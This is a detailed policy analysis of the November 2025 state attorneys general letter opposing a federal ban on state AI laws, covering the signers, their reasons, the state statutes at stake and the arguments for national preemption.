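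Rogers gave the most specific reason. He said that, by custom, negotiators add an outside measure only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it". The four corners are the chairman and the senior member of the other party on the responsible committee in each chamber. In the summer those committees had been House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, whose senior Democrats, Frank Pallone and Maria Cantwell, had both fought the first ban. If Rogers meant the same committees, the custom allowed either Democrat to block the measure. By early December he was also saying that the ban had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

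Senate rules made that lack of support hard to overcome, because the bill needed 60 votes. Bullock calculated that Republicans would need seven Democrats to reach that number, even if no Republicans defected. It is not known how many Democrats would have opposed the whole defence bill to stop the ban. If the ban had led 18 of the 77 senators who voted for the final version to withhold their votes, the bill would have fallen short of 60.

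Outside observers put more weight on what the sponsors offered. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that Scalise and Cruz had united child-safety groups, Trump's populist supporters, AI safety advocates and the left by twice proposing to override state laws without a meaningful federal standard. Bullock had predicted on 24 November that a ban would have a realistic chance only if it included substantive federal policy.

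Some members of Congress, including at least some Democrats, objected to the terms of the ban rather than to preemption itself. Wittman accepted the complaint about a patchwork of state laws but did not want to remove them without a thoughtful framework to replace them. Schatz distinguished a federal standard that overrides the states from this plan, which he said amounted to telling them "none of you all can do anything until we figure it out". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the following June that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had signed Matsui's letter, had co-written a draft bill with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development.

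Transformer's account is weaker on one point, because some of the drafts reportedly did contain federal standards. Without the texts, it is impossible to tell whether those standards were too weak to attract Democrats or came too late to be negotiated. Scalise conceded barely two weeks after his announcement, so lateness alone might have been enough to defeat the attempt.

### The influence of the attorneys general

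No source isolates the effect of the attorneys general's letter. Scalise, Thune and Rogers did not mention it in their reported explanations, and neither did Transformer or Bloomberg. ARI had good reason to advertise the breadth of the opposition, but MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* credited "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers, and other public advocates", a list that could include attorneys general only among the "other public advocates".

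Wittman had predicted the ban's removal five days before the attorneys general wrote, and Rogers had declared his opposition by the end of that same week, so the letter cannot have caused either. But it arrived a week before Scalise gave up, while the provision was still formally unresolved, and may have discouraged wavering Republicans from accepting a compromise. That is plausible because a letter with Republican signers was harder to dismiss than one from Markey and Warren. However, 103 Republican state legislators had made the same appeal a day earlier, and no member of Congress is on record as having changed position because of either letter.

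The May letter's influence is easier to see. Markey and Warren listed attorneys general among the opponents of the summer's ban. Matsui's group, writing the day after the November letter, cited the 40 attorneys general from May rather than the 36 from November. On 2 December, Adams quoted the May letter at length in the Daily Signal to show its conservative readers that chief law enforcement officers in dozens of states supported AI laws like those in Texas. The attorneys general's opposition was thus already part of the case against a ban before they wrote again, and the November letter probably served more to confirm that they still opposed one than to persuade others.

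## Who signed the November letter and who did not

Attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands) signed the letter of 25 November 2025. That makes 36 of the country's 56 offices. The other 18 states, Guam and Puerto Rico did not sign.

Published counts of the signers differ. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* listed 35 states and the District of Columbia, which is right only if the three territories count as states. *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws* (Riley, 2025) correctly listed 32 states but left out the District and the three territories. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, announced 37 signers, according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025).

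The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025) also made an error on its web page for the letter, which lists NE (Nebraska) among the signers instead of NV (Nevada). NAAG's 26 November press release names Nevada, as do the lists that North Carolina and Idaho published.

### The party split

*Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, a 2026 review by the law firm Cohen Seglias, lists the signers as 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents, who are the territories' attorneys general. A state-by-state check confirms the numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The table groups all 56 offices by which of the two letters they signed.

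| Letters signed | Democrats | Republicans | Territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and November | Arizona, California, Connecticut, Delaware, District of Columbia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, North Carolina, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont, Washington, Wisconsin | Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah | American Samoa, US Virgin Islands |
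| November only | None | Idaho | Northern Mariana Islands |
| May only | Colorado | Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Virginia | None |
| Neither | None | Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, West Virginia, Wyoming | Guam, Puerto Rico |

Every Democratic attorney general except Colorado's signed in November. Republicans held the office in 28 states, and 11 of them signed. The Democrats and the three territories supplied the other 25 signatures, bringing the total to exactly the 36 needed to make a letter NAAG policy.

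Eleven Republicans signed, a minority of the party's attorneys general but a large number for a letter opposing something President Trump had publicly demanded a week earlier. The two parties' attorneys general spent much of 2025 on opposite sides in court. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) counts more than 60 suits by Democratic attorneys general against the Trump administration by mid-November. When 22 Democrats filed a brief in June against sending National Guard troops to California, 26 Republicans signed one supporting it.

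Four attorneys general led the November letter: John Formella of New Hampshire and Derek Brown of Utah, both Republicans, and Letitia James of New York and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, both Democrats. Only Formella had also led the May letter.

### What changed after May

The May letter had 40 signers. Six of them did not sign in November (Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia), and two new offices did (Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands), bringing the total to 36. The number of Republican signers fell from 15 to 11, and the number of Democrats from 23 to 22.

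Colorado is the only one of the six with an explanation on record. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser told congressional leaders that he was writing separately to stress some of his colleagues' points and to add views from his experience in Colorado. Like them, he opposed a "blanket and broad moratorium". He didn't explain why he hadn't signed the November letter as well.

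None of the five Republicans is known to have publicly given a reason for not signing. Virginia's Jason Miyares had just lost the November election to Jay Jones, a Democrat, but he was still in office when the letter went out, and no evidence links his defeat to his absence from it. Lack of time is also a poor explanation, because in May the attorneys general gathered 40 signatures within five days of the first ban's publication, and in November they had eight days from the first report of the plan.

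Trump's involvement is a more likely cause. He had not campaigned openly for the ban in May, but by 25 November he had told Congress to pass one, so a Republican who signed was contradicting him directly. This would explain the direction of the change, but it is a guess, and Idaho's Republican attorney general moved the other way.

### The 18 states that did not sign

Eighteen states did not sign the letter (Cohen Seglias lists all 18 but gives the total as 17). Their absence does not show that they supported a federal ban.

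Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, did not sign the November letter, but he had signed the May letter and publicly welcomed the Senate's 99–1 vote in July. In his office's *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium*, he said states were "uniquely situated" to regulate AI and thanked both Arkansas senators for their help. The state's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, had organised the Republican governors' letter against the same ban, according to her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. Griffin may have changed his mind by November, but he is not on record as having done so.

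Florida signed neither letter, and the evidence from the state concerns its governor more than its attorney general. But in early December 2025, while announcing plans for state AI legislation, Governor Ron DeSantis said a ten-year preemption would let a handful of technology companies drive the train while "we're just along for the ride" (WUSF, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025) adds that he wanted new rules on data privacy, children's use of AI and data centres, and that local governments would be able to reject data centres.

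Other Florida Republicans disagreed with him. The state House later declined to hear his proposed AI bill of rights, siding with the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went on to investigate OpenAI over its alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. The investigation gives Uthmeier some interest in keeping state law enforceable against AI companies, but it does not establish his position on preemption.

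Cohen Seglias also presents Texas as an opponent of the ban, citing the state's laws protecting children from AI and objections from politicians of both parties. This is weak evidence of Attorney General Ken Paxton's own position. FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws* noted that he did not sign the letter. Paxton was willing to use state law against technology companies, and in May 2025 he announced a $1.375 billion settlement with Google over data privacy. He may have thought such cases safe from a ban on AI laws, preferred not to oppose Trump, or had some other reason for not signing.

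Many of the attorneys general who did not sign in November were still worried about AI and willing to press the industry over it, judging by their other letters that year. Weaver and colleagues list an August letter in which 47 attorneys general urged technology companies to do more against deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images). Only 36 offices signed in November, so at least 11 of the 20 that did not sign had signed the August letter. In a second letter that month, 44 wrote to companies about children and chatbots, and in December 42 demanded that 13 companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings. Writing to a company presumably carries less political risk for a Republican than telling Congress to refuse the president.

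The Republicans who did not sign did not organise a reply. According to Cohen Seglias, neither the Republican nor the Democratic association of attorneys general sent its own letter before or after NAAG's.

### Why Republicans signed

Raúl Labrador of Idaho, the one Republican who signed in November but not in May, gave the most absolute reason. He said he would never back the federal government in "telling a state what it can and cannot do" to keep its citizens safe within the limits of the Constitution. Taken literally, this means he would not support even a strict federal AI law if it overrode Idaho's.

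Labrador's practical example was a state law that makes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse a crime. The law had already led to its first felony conviction, according to *Attorney General Labrador Pushes Back Against Federal Overreach*, from the Idaho Attorney General's Office. The House's ban from the summer would have spared the law because it is a criminal law, but Labrador could not have known whether the unpublished November version would too.

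Labrador's office also said that he was part of the bipartisan group of attorneys general that successfully opposed the summer's ban, but his name is not on the May letter. He may have opposed the ban in some other way, or the claim may be boilerplate. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) contains a nearly identical sentence about Jackson, who did sign in May, and the two announcements share whole passages on the dangers of AI.

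Other Republican signers had given their reasons in May. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti said in his office's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) that state and federal efforts combined had been "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from the big technology companies, and that AI amplified every risk those companies had posed. On that view, removing the states would weaken protection that was already marginal.

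South Carolina Attorney General Alan Wilson objected in his office's *Attorney General Alan Wilson fights back federal proposal* (2025) that Congress wanted to "tie our hands" instead of offering real solutions. He also called the ban a "one-size-fits-all mandate", although it did not require AI companies to do anything. InDepthNH's *Formella Joins Effort Opposing Prohibiting States from Enforcing Artificial Intelligence Regulations* reported milder comments from Formella, who spoke of AI's "immense potential" and of risks that officials had to address responsibly.

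These reasons do not divide neatly by party. James, a New York Democrat, told Reuters that every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations", which is close to Labrador's position. Jackson, another Democrat, complained that Congress had failed to create safeguards and now wanted to block the states from doing so. A bill with strong federal rules would have answered Jackson's complaint but not Labrador's, and might well have split the signers. They could agree in November because the proposal, as far as anyone outside the talks could tell, took power from the states and set few or no federal rules.

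### The Jackson–Brown task force

On 13 November 2025, twelve days before the letter, two of its four leaders, Jackson and Brown, announced a bipartisan AI Task Force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The Attorney General Alliance, which is separate from NAAG, runs the task force's meetings.

The task force would identify new problems with AI so that attorneys general were ready for them, develop "basic safeguards" that developers should follow, especially to protect children, and provide a standing forum for coordinating responses, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025). Duffy reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* that Jackson and Brown expected more state regulators and AI companies to join.

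The safeguards would be voluntary, as MeriTalk noted, and the task force has no legal power of its own, though its members do. An attorney general who helped write a safeguard can later cite, in a consumer-protection case, that a company failed to follow it or falsely claimed to have followed it. NAAG's airline guidelines worked in a similar way until federal preemption undid them. A broad ban on state AI laws could have done the same to the task force's safeguards, leaving companies free to ignore them.

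OpenAI took part even though it was also asking for national standards to replace a patchwork of state rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that state attorneys general had "a key role" in making sure that AI earned people's trust. The two positions are compatible if the attorneys general enforce national standards or ordinary consumer law, but not if each state writes its own rules for AI, which is what James wanted to protect.

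The task force first met on 14 January 2026, after Congress passed the defence bill without a ban and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The law firm Orrick describes the meeting in its newsletter, *State Attorney General Update* (2026). Jackson called AI "the issue of our time" and weighed medical advances against deepfakes and robocalls. Brown said that attorneys general can often act faster than legislatures and might sometimes have to sue.

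The participating states raised concerns about child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy and security, and also discussed the jobs and businesses that AI could create. Afterwards, the attorneys general told reporters that federal efforts to preempt the states raised constitutional concerns. Jackson and Brown said their priorities were deepfake pornography, the effects of chatbots on children and holding large technology companies accountable for harmful content. They were also seriously worried about fake videos of election candidates. They said their own offices were using AI more and were still working out policies for it.

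### How lawyers read the letter in January 2026

Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises companies, discussed the letter in *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban (Podcast)* (2026), dated 6 January. The episode presented the attorneys general as pushing back against a proposed ban, although Congress had left the ban out of the defence bill that Trump signed nearly three weeks earlier. The firm based the episode on its 2 December blog post, which predicted that attorneys general would remain vocal critics of any federal attempt to limit their authority. Its advice that companies' legal, compliance and marketing teams follow both state and federal developments still applied.

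On 9 January, Weaver and colleagues, three lawyers at Jenner & Block, treated the letter as one of several moves by attorneys general to fill a gap left by the White House's light-touch approach to AI, along with the letters to technology companies and the new task force. They expected this work to continue in 2026, particularly if Congress remained deadlocked over federal rules.

That reading fits Jackson, who said at the task force's launch that Congress had not put basic protections in place and "we can't wait". It fits Labrador less well, because he objected to federal control itself. Companies that expected the attorneys general to step back once Congress filled the gap would have been relying on only some of the signers.

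## What the November letter argued and which state laws it defended

The 36 attorneys general had different reasons for signing, but they agreed that AI is already hurting people and that states have passed laws against some of the harm while Congress has not. They argued that rules for AI must change quickly because the technology does, and that a broad ban on state laws, with no federal rules behind it, would leave people exposed. They said Congress should work with the states instead.

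### The argument

The signers were particularly concerned about chatbots. In a passage that Morristown Minute quotes, they said they were "deeply troubled by sycophantic and delusional generative AI outputs", which they linked to mental illness, suicide and violence. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever its user tells it, which is dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. They also objected to AI "companions" that engage children in sexual role-play, encourage suicide, promote eating disorders or urge children to choose the AI over their friends and families. The North Carolina Department of Justice also mentioned "grandparent scams", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble and can now use AI to copy the relative's voice.

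The lead states cited recent press reports of these harms, which are good evidence that such cases happen but not of how often. Some signers had also encountered these problems in their own work. The Idaho Attorney General's *AG Labrador Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sexual Exploitation Risks* (2025) describes a letter, led by Alan Wilson of South Carolina, that asked Meta whether its AI could still take part in sexual role-play on its platforms and gave the company until 10 June to reply.

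According to Kelley Drye, the signers wanted states to be able to pass "narrowly tailored" laws to "complement longstanding" consumer-protection statutes. Supporters of a ban, such as Leading the Future, thought existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough. A general consumer-protection statute lets an attorney general sue a company that lies to its customers, but it does little for a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her, because no sale was involved.

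The signers also argued that AI requires "agile regulatory responses", a phrase quoted in CNHI's *Pa. laws regulating AI at risk of potential federal moratorium*. They said that 50 states trying different rules would learn what works, and called the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea that goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina had made the point about speed when he launched the task force with Derek Brown, saying in the Utah Attorney General's announcement, "AI is moving fast, and so are the risks." Brandeis assumed that a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country, which is less certain for AI because a company may change a product everywhere to satisfy one state.

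The signers warned of "disastrous consequences" if "federal inaction" was combined with "a rushed, broad federal preemption", as Morristown Minute quotes them. A narrow federal law that set real standards would have fit neither description. The signers told Congress that the states "look forward to working with you on a substantive effort", and North Carolina's announcement referred to "meaningful federal standards", but neither NAAG nor the lead states' announcements specified what those standards should require.

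The attorneys general also responded to the claim that state rules would help China catch up. According to MLex, they wrote that the United States needed to be ready to lead internationally and that a moratorium "would put us behind" by preventing the states from acting.

### Seven kinds of state law

NAAG's announcement listed types of state law rather than individual statutes. These types differ a good deal in what they require of people and who enforces them.

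**Sexual deepfakes.** Pennsylvania's legislature voted overwhelmingly in 2024 to outlaw sharing AI-generated deepfake pornography. In 2025 it added the offence of digital forgery, which covers knowingly making a fake likeness of a person to defraud or injure someone. Police and prosecutors enforce both. CNHI reported that Dave Sunday, the state's Republican attorney general, announced the arrest of two men accused of possessing AI-made child sexual abuse images a day before announcing that he had signed the letter.

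Wisconsin's law on election deepfakes requires a label on paid political audio and video that uses synthetic media, but does not ban the deepfakes themselves. A campaign that omits the label faces a civil penalty, enforced by the state's Ethics Commission, which oversees campaign finance.

**Rent-setting algorithms.** Rival landlords can raise rents together without speaking to each other if they feed their data into one program and follow its advice. In October 2025, New York passed a law that bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several of them. The ban is part of the state's antitrust law, which the attorney general enforces, and applies whether or not the software uses AI.

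**Spam calls.** In California, a live person must introduce an automated sales call before the recording starts. Since 2025, that person has also had to say whether the recording uses an AI-generated voice. The state's Public Utilities Commission can fine violators up to $500 a call. The Federal Communications Commission had also acted, ruling in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, so callers generally need consent to use them.

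Utah, whose attorney general co-led the letter, has a fairly mild disclosure rule. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. A vague complaint about robotic answers would not count. People in licensed occupations have a stricter duty. When the AI interaction is high-risk, they must tell clients prominently without being asked, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law, and the 2024 version allowed its director to fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation.

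Tennessee's ELVIS Act extends the right of publicity, a person's right to control how others use their identity, to AI copies of a voice. The person copied can sue, and so can a record company that has the artist under an exclusive contract. A similar Utah law fits NAAG's phrase "identity protection for endorsements" even more closely. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that Utah expanded it in 2025 to cover AI-generated likenesses in advertising, fundraising and endorsements.

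**Automated decisions.** Twenty states had comprehensive data privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions and required businesses to assess their risks. The Texas law, for example, lets people refuse automated profiling that feeds into a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as one about a loan. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce it, so Ken Paxton, who did not sign the letter, stood to lose some of his authority under a ban that reached privacy laws.

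Attorneys general are the main enforcers of only two of these seven laws, New York's and Texas's, so the signers were defending their states' power more than their offices' power.

The listed laws also do little about the harms that the signers described most vividly. A ban on deepfakes or a limit on rent-setting software does nothing about a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and a notice that the chatbot is a machine helps only a little. Some states had more relevant laws. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. California had passed a similar law that would take effect in January. Utah had set disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots and banned unlabelled advertisements in their conversations. NAAG's announcement mentioned none of these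 three laws. The states' most important powers against chatbots in November were probably their general consumer-protection statutes and their freedom to pass more laws.

### Three laws under the budget bill's wording

The November ban had no published text, but applying the House budget bill's wording to particular statutes suggests which ones were at risk. Under that wording, a state law that regulated AI would be blocked unless it carried criminal penalties or treated AI and comparable non-AI products alike.

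According to the Idaho Attorney General, a state statute makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive, possess or access images of child sexual abuse created with generative AI. The statute punishes people for what they do with images and sets no rules for how developers build image generators. A prosecutor could therefore have argued that it did not regulate AI systems. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, raised the same distinction between a technology and its outputs when considering Wisconsin's election law, and thought it might matter in court.

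Idaho could have continued to prosecute under the House text without winning that argument, because the text exempted criminal provisions and the Idaho offence is a felony. As introduced, the Idaho bill carried up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to Miller (2024), in *House Bill 465*, a review for the Idaho Freedom Foundation.

Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* reported that the House Rules Committee added the protection for criminal laws shortly before the vote of 22 May. The text that 40 attorneys general had attacked on 16 May did not contain it. Under that text, Idaho would have had to rely on an exception for laws that treat AI and other tools alike. Its bill did so, since it covered any obscene "visual depiction" of a child, "including" AI-made ones. But read literally, the exception also required a law's main purpose to be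 promoting AI, which was plainly not Idaho's aim, so the statute's position was doubtful. The committee's addition made the statute safe. The Senate version of 5 June left out that protection and made its position doubtful again, at least for a state that took the Senate's money.

The federal ban would almost certainly have voided Utah's disclosure law. The law imposes a duty on businesses because they use generative AI, and the duty does not apply to programs that pick their replies from a script. Breaking it leads to an administrative fine, not a criminal conviction. Haykel also rated the law as likely to be void.

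The signers wanted narrow new laws to fill gaps in general ones. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether it is human. If the chatbot falsely says yes, Utah might have a case under its general law against deceptive practices. If the chatbot changes the subject, that case is much weaker, because the shop has not made a false statement. Utah's disclosure law covers both situations, because in each the shop has failed to give the answer the law requires.

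Another section of Utah's law is harder to classify. It says a business accused of breaking consumer-protection law cannot defend itself by blaming generative AI for the violation. Utah could have argued that this only holds AI users to the rules that everyone else must follow. But a company could have replied that the House text listed "civil liability" among the requirements it restricted.

A scammer who copies a grandson's voice to get $5,000 from his grandmother commits fraud whether he uses AI or does an impression. An ordinary criminal fraud statute does not regulate AI, and the exception for criminal penalties would have protected it anyway. An attorney general's civil case against a company would have been slightly less secure because of the drafting problem with "and". The R Street Institute expected that courts might resolve any ambiguity by limiting the ban to laws directly about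 AI, partly because of the presumption against preemption, which may not apply to an express ban.

| Question | Idaho's image ban | Utah's disclosure law | Ordinary fraud statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it regulate AI systems? | Arguably not, since it concerns images | Yes | Probably not |
| Is breaking it a crime? | Yes | No | Yes in a criminal case, no in a civil one |
| Does it treat AI and non-AI products alike? | Yes | No | Yes |
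| Result under the House text | Survives | Falls | Survives in a criminal case, probably survives in a civil one |

Several signers suggested that the ban threatened criminal laws that the House text would have spared. Labrador cited Idaho's image ban, Sunday cited Pennsylvania's deepfake law, and Jackson's office cited North Carolina's laws against using AI for child pornography, revenge porn and sextortion (blackmailing someone with sexual images). Jackson also said that removing state authority would "make it easier for criminals and scammers to hurt people". Under the House text, states could still have prosecuted the criminals and scammers, but they would have lost civil rules for businesses, such as Utah's.

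Haykel reviewed 16 enacted state laws and rated six as likely to be void under the House or Senate text, eight as possibly void and two as unlikely to be. The six included Colorado's law on AI discrimination, Illinois's rules for AI in hiring and California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data. The two safest laws, from California and New Hampshire, governed only how state agencies used AI. Haykel's paper came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was campaigning against the ban, but the ratings seem fair. For instance, Haykel rated the ELVIS Act as only possibly void, because Tennessee could argue that the act just closed a loophole in an older law that applied to everyone.

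It also rated laws on children's social media feeds in New York, Connecticut and Utah as possibly void, although AI was not the legislatures' main concern. Feeds that choose posts for each user fit the House's broad definitions, and the laws restricting them carry mostly civil penalties. These laws support the signers' complaint about breadth better than the example of child abuse images does.

### A reply to an unpublished text

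The signers could not be sure exactly what proposal they were opposing. According to North Carolina's announcement, "public reporting" indicated that lawmakers "may attempt" to add a ban to the defence bill. Some of the proposals would reportedly have left child safety to the states.

Such an exemption would have removed a large part of the signers' case, because chatbots that harm children were near the centre of their argument and states could still have acted against those chatbots. If the bill had also included a federal transparency standard, the charge of federal inaction would have been weaker too. The signers could still have cited elderly victims of scams, adults with delusions, tenants and job applicants, but their case would have been less alarming.

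The attorneys general had reason not to count on an exemption. The summer's five-year compromise had also promised to protect children, but its burden test undercut that promise. The new promise was even less reliable because it was known only from press reports. Waiting for the text would also have been risky, because Congress could not amend the final bill.

The attorneys general were more careful in their request than in some of their rhetoric. They asked Congress not to put a moratorium into the defence bill and not to preempt the states broadly. They could object to settling the question that way without knowing the exact draft. But the letter was weak evidence against a narrow bill with real federal standards, and opponents of any preemption could not fairly cite all 36 signers in support.

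### Whether the states acted faster than Congress

AI-made images of child sexual abuse are a good comparison because attorneys general went to Congress about them first. In September 2023, the attorneys general of all 50 states and four territories asked Congress to explicitly prohibit such images and to set up a group to study how to protect children from AI, as Axios' *Attorneys general* (2023) reported. Idaho's legislators introduced their bill on such images on 2 February 2024, and it became law 53 days later, on 26 March, according to BillTrack50 (2024).

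Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, 20 months after the attorneys general had written and nearly 14 months after Idaho's law. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Federal prosecutors could already use older obscenity law against some AI-made images of child abuse. North Carolina's announcement was correct that Congress had not enacted "comprehensive" protections, though it had enacted some.

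Data privacy is a better example of federal failure. The Carnegie Endowment calls it the nearest precedent for the fight over AI, with states passing differing laws in the absence of a federal one while members of Congress, particularly Republicans, pressed to override them. Disagreement over preemption helped defeat the recent federal privacy bills. By November 2025, 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws and Congress had not passed one. The attorneys general had good reason to fear that a "temporary" gap in AI rules could last for years.

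National counts also show that states are active on AI, though the counts are easy to misread. The Spokesman-Review, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. The conference counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states that year, so roughly nine in ten bills were not adopted. Senator Cantwell said that 24 states had adopted AI legislation in 2024, including her own, Washington. But Washington's law created a task force in the attorney general's office to study AI, which does not directly protect anyone from it. Washington legislators then introduced at least 22 AI bills in 2025.

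The states' laws also differed widely in scope, which the numbers don't show. Idaho had "not engaged with AI policy broadly", in the words of MultiState's *Idaho AI Policy Overview*, but in 2024 it passed separate laws on sexual deepfakes of adults, AI-made child abuse images and political deepfakes. California went much further, with rules for developers of the most advanced models and requirements that companies disclose information about training data and provide ways to detect AI-generated content. Under a ban, Californians would have lost more existing protection than Idahoans, who would mainly have lost the chance to pass further laws.

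States had passed some AI laws quickly but had not yet begun to apply them when the attorneys general wrote. Colorado adopted its law against AI discrimination in May 2024, then postponed it under pressure from industry. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that several of California's rules also would not take effect until 2026. Because these laws were not yet in force, the signers could cite them to show that states had acted, but could not yet show that the laws worked.

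Utah's experience best supports the claim that states can adjust as they learn. Utah passed its AI disclosure law in March 2024. A year later it narrowed the law to require most businesses to disclose their use of AI only when a customer clearly asked, and it passed separate rules for mental health chatbots. The legislature amended the disclosure law again in 2026. Such revisions would have had no practical effect under the House's ten-year ban on enforcement.

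## The case for one national rule, and the letters from California and Colorado

Supporters of preemption objected to the variety in state laws that the attorneys general praised. A company usually sells a chatbot or a hiring tool online to the whole country, so it may have to follow the rules of every state where it has customers. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary, describes one hiring tool subject to three sets of rules. California requires four years of records and tests for bias, Colorado's law called for a separate impact assessment, and New York City requires an independent audit and its own form of notice. Each place also defines key terms differently, so a company cannot assume that work done for one will satisfy another.

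Chatbot laws have started to diverge too. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who mention self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Georgia's SB 540 also covers chatbots embedded in other companies' platforms, which earlier proposals did not. Engine represents start-ups, which are most at risk from such differences.

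### The argument for preemption

Reading a statute takes a lawyer about as long whether the client has ten employees or ten thousand, so the cost is hardest for small companies to absorb. This is the main argument of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm. Its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that differing state laws may burden the large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech", its name for start-ups, which would have to pull engineers away from building the product. The firm has a financial interest because it invests in start-ups, but politicians without that interest have agreed. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that Glenn Youngkin, then Virginia's Republican governor, vetoed an AI bill in 2025 partly because smaller firms "lack large legal compliance departments".

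A second complaint is that one large state can in effect legislate for people in other states, who cannot vote for its legislators. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, say that nationwide companies are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". Something like this has happened with privacy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a national company generally follows California's rules everywhere, although it still has to reconcile twenty states' definitions of terms such as "sensitive data".

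The two complaints are in tension, because companies that follow the strictest state face one demanding set of rules rather than fifty. They face both problems only where the strictest state's rules don't meet the other states' requirements, as with the privacy definitions.

President Trump made both complaints in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He objected to "50 different regulatory regimes", which he said were especially hard on start-ups, and to state laws that "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Lawyers who favour preemption base the second complaint on the Constitution. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told a House subcommittee that the founders had settled the roles of Congress and the states when they abandoned the looser union of the Articles of Confederation. On this basis,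 a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* proposes that Congress govern the national AI market and that states police harmful uses of AI within their borders.

The urgency in the case for one national rule comes from competition with China. In February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors, Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz said that the United States was at "a Sputnik moment". He told Marketplace, in *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), that the country could not compete if companies had to comply with different laws in different states.

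The comparison with Europe is the weakest part of the argument for one national rule, because it concerns how much regulation there is more than who writes it. The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, warns that American states could cause delays like those in Europe, where Apple and Meta held back AI products. But Apple and Meta blamed European regulation, including an EU-wide law, not differences between European countries. A single strict federal law could slow American companies in the same way.

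Most defenders of preemption say they want federal rules to replace state ones. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says Congress should protect individuals and families while safeguarding innovation. Leading the Future, a political committee that a16z helps fund, had asked for less in November. The airline law of 1978 is a respectable precedent for preemption without replacement rules. It loosened federal control as well, because Congress expected competition to serve passengers better. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the ban on AI laws was much broader. The equivalent in 1978 would have been a ban on state laws regulating airplanes, not just fares, routes and services.

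### What the cost estimates measure

Two of the argument's most active defenders concede that they lack good data. Under one constitutional test, a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". Both men work for Andreessen Horowitz, so the admission carries some weight. They want legislatures to publish estimates of costs and benefits before passing AI laws, and companies to report their compliance costs anonymously. They also want attorneys general to publish regular audits of what their own state's AI laws achieve and what other states' laws cost their residents.

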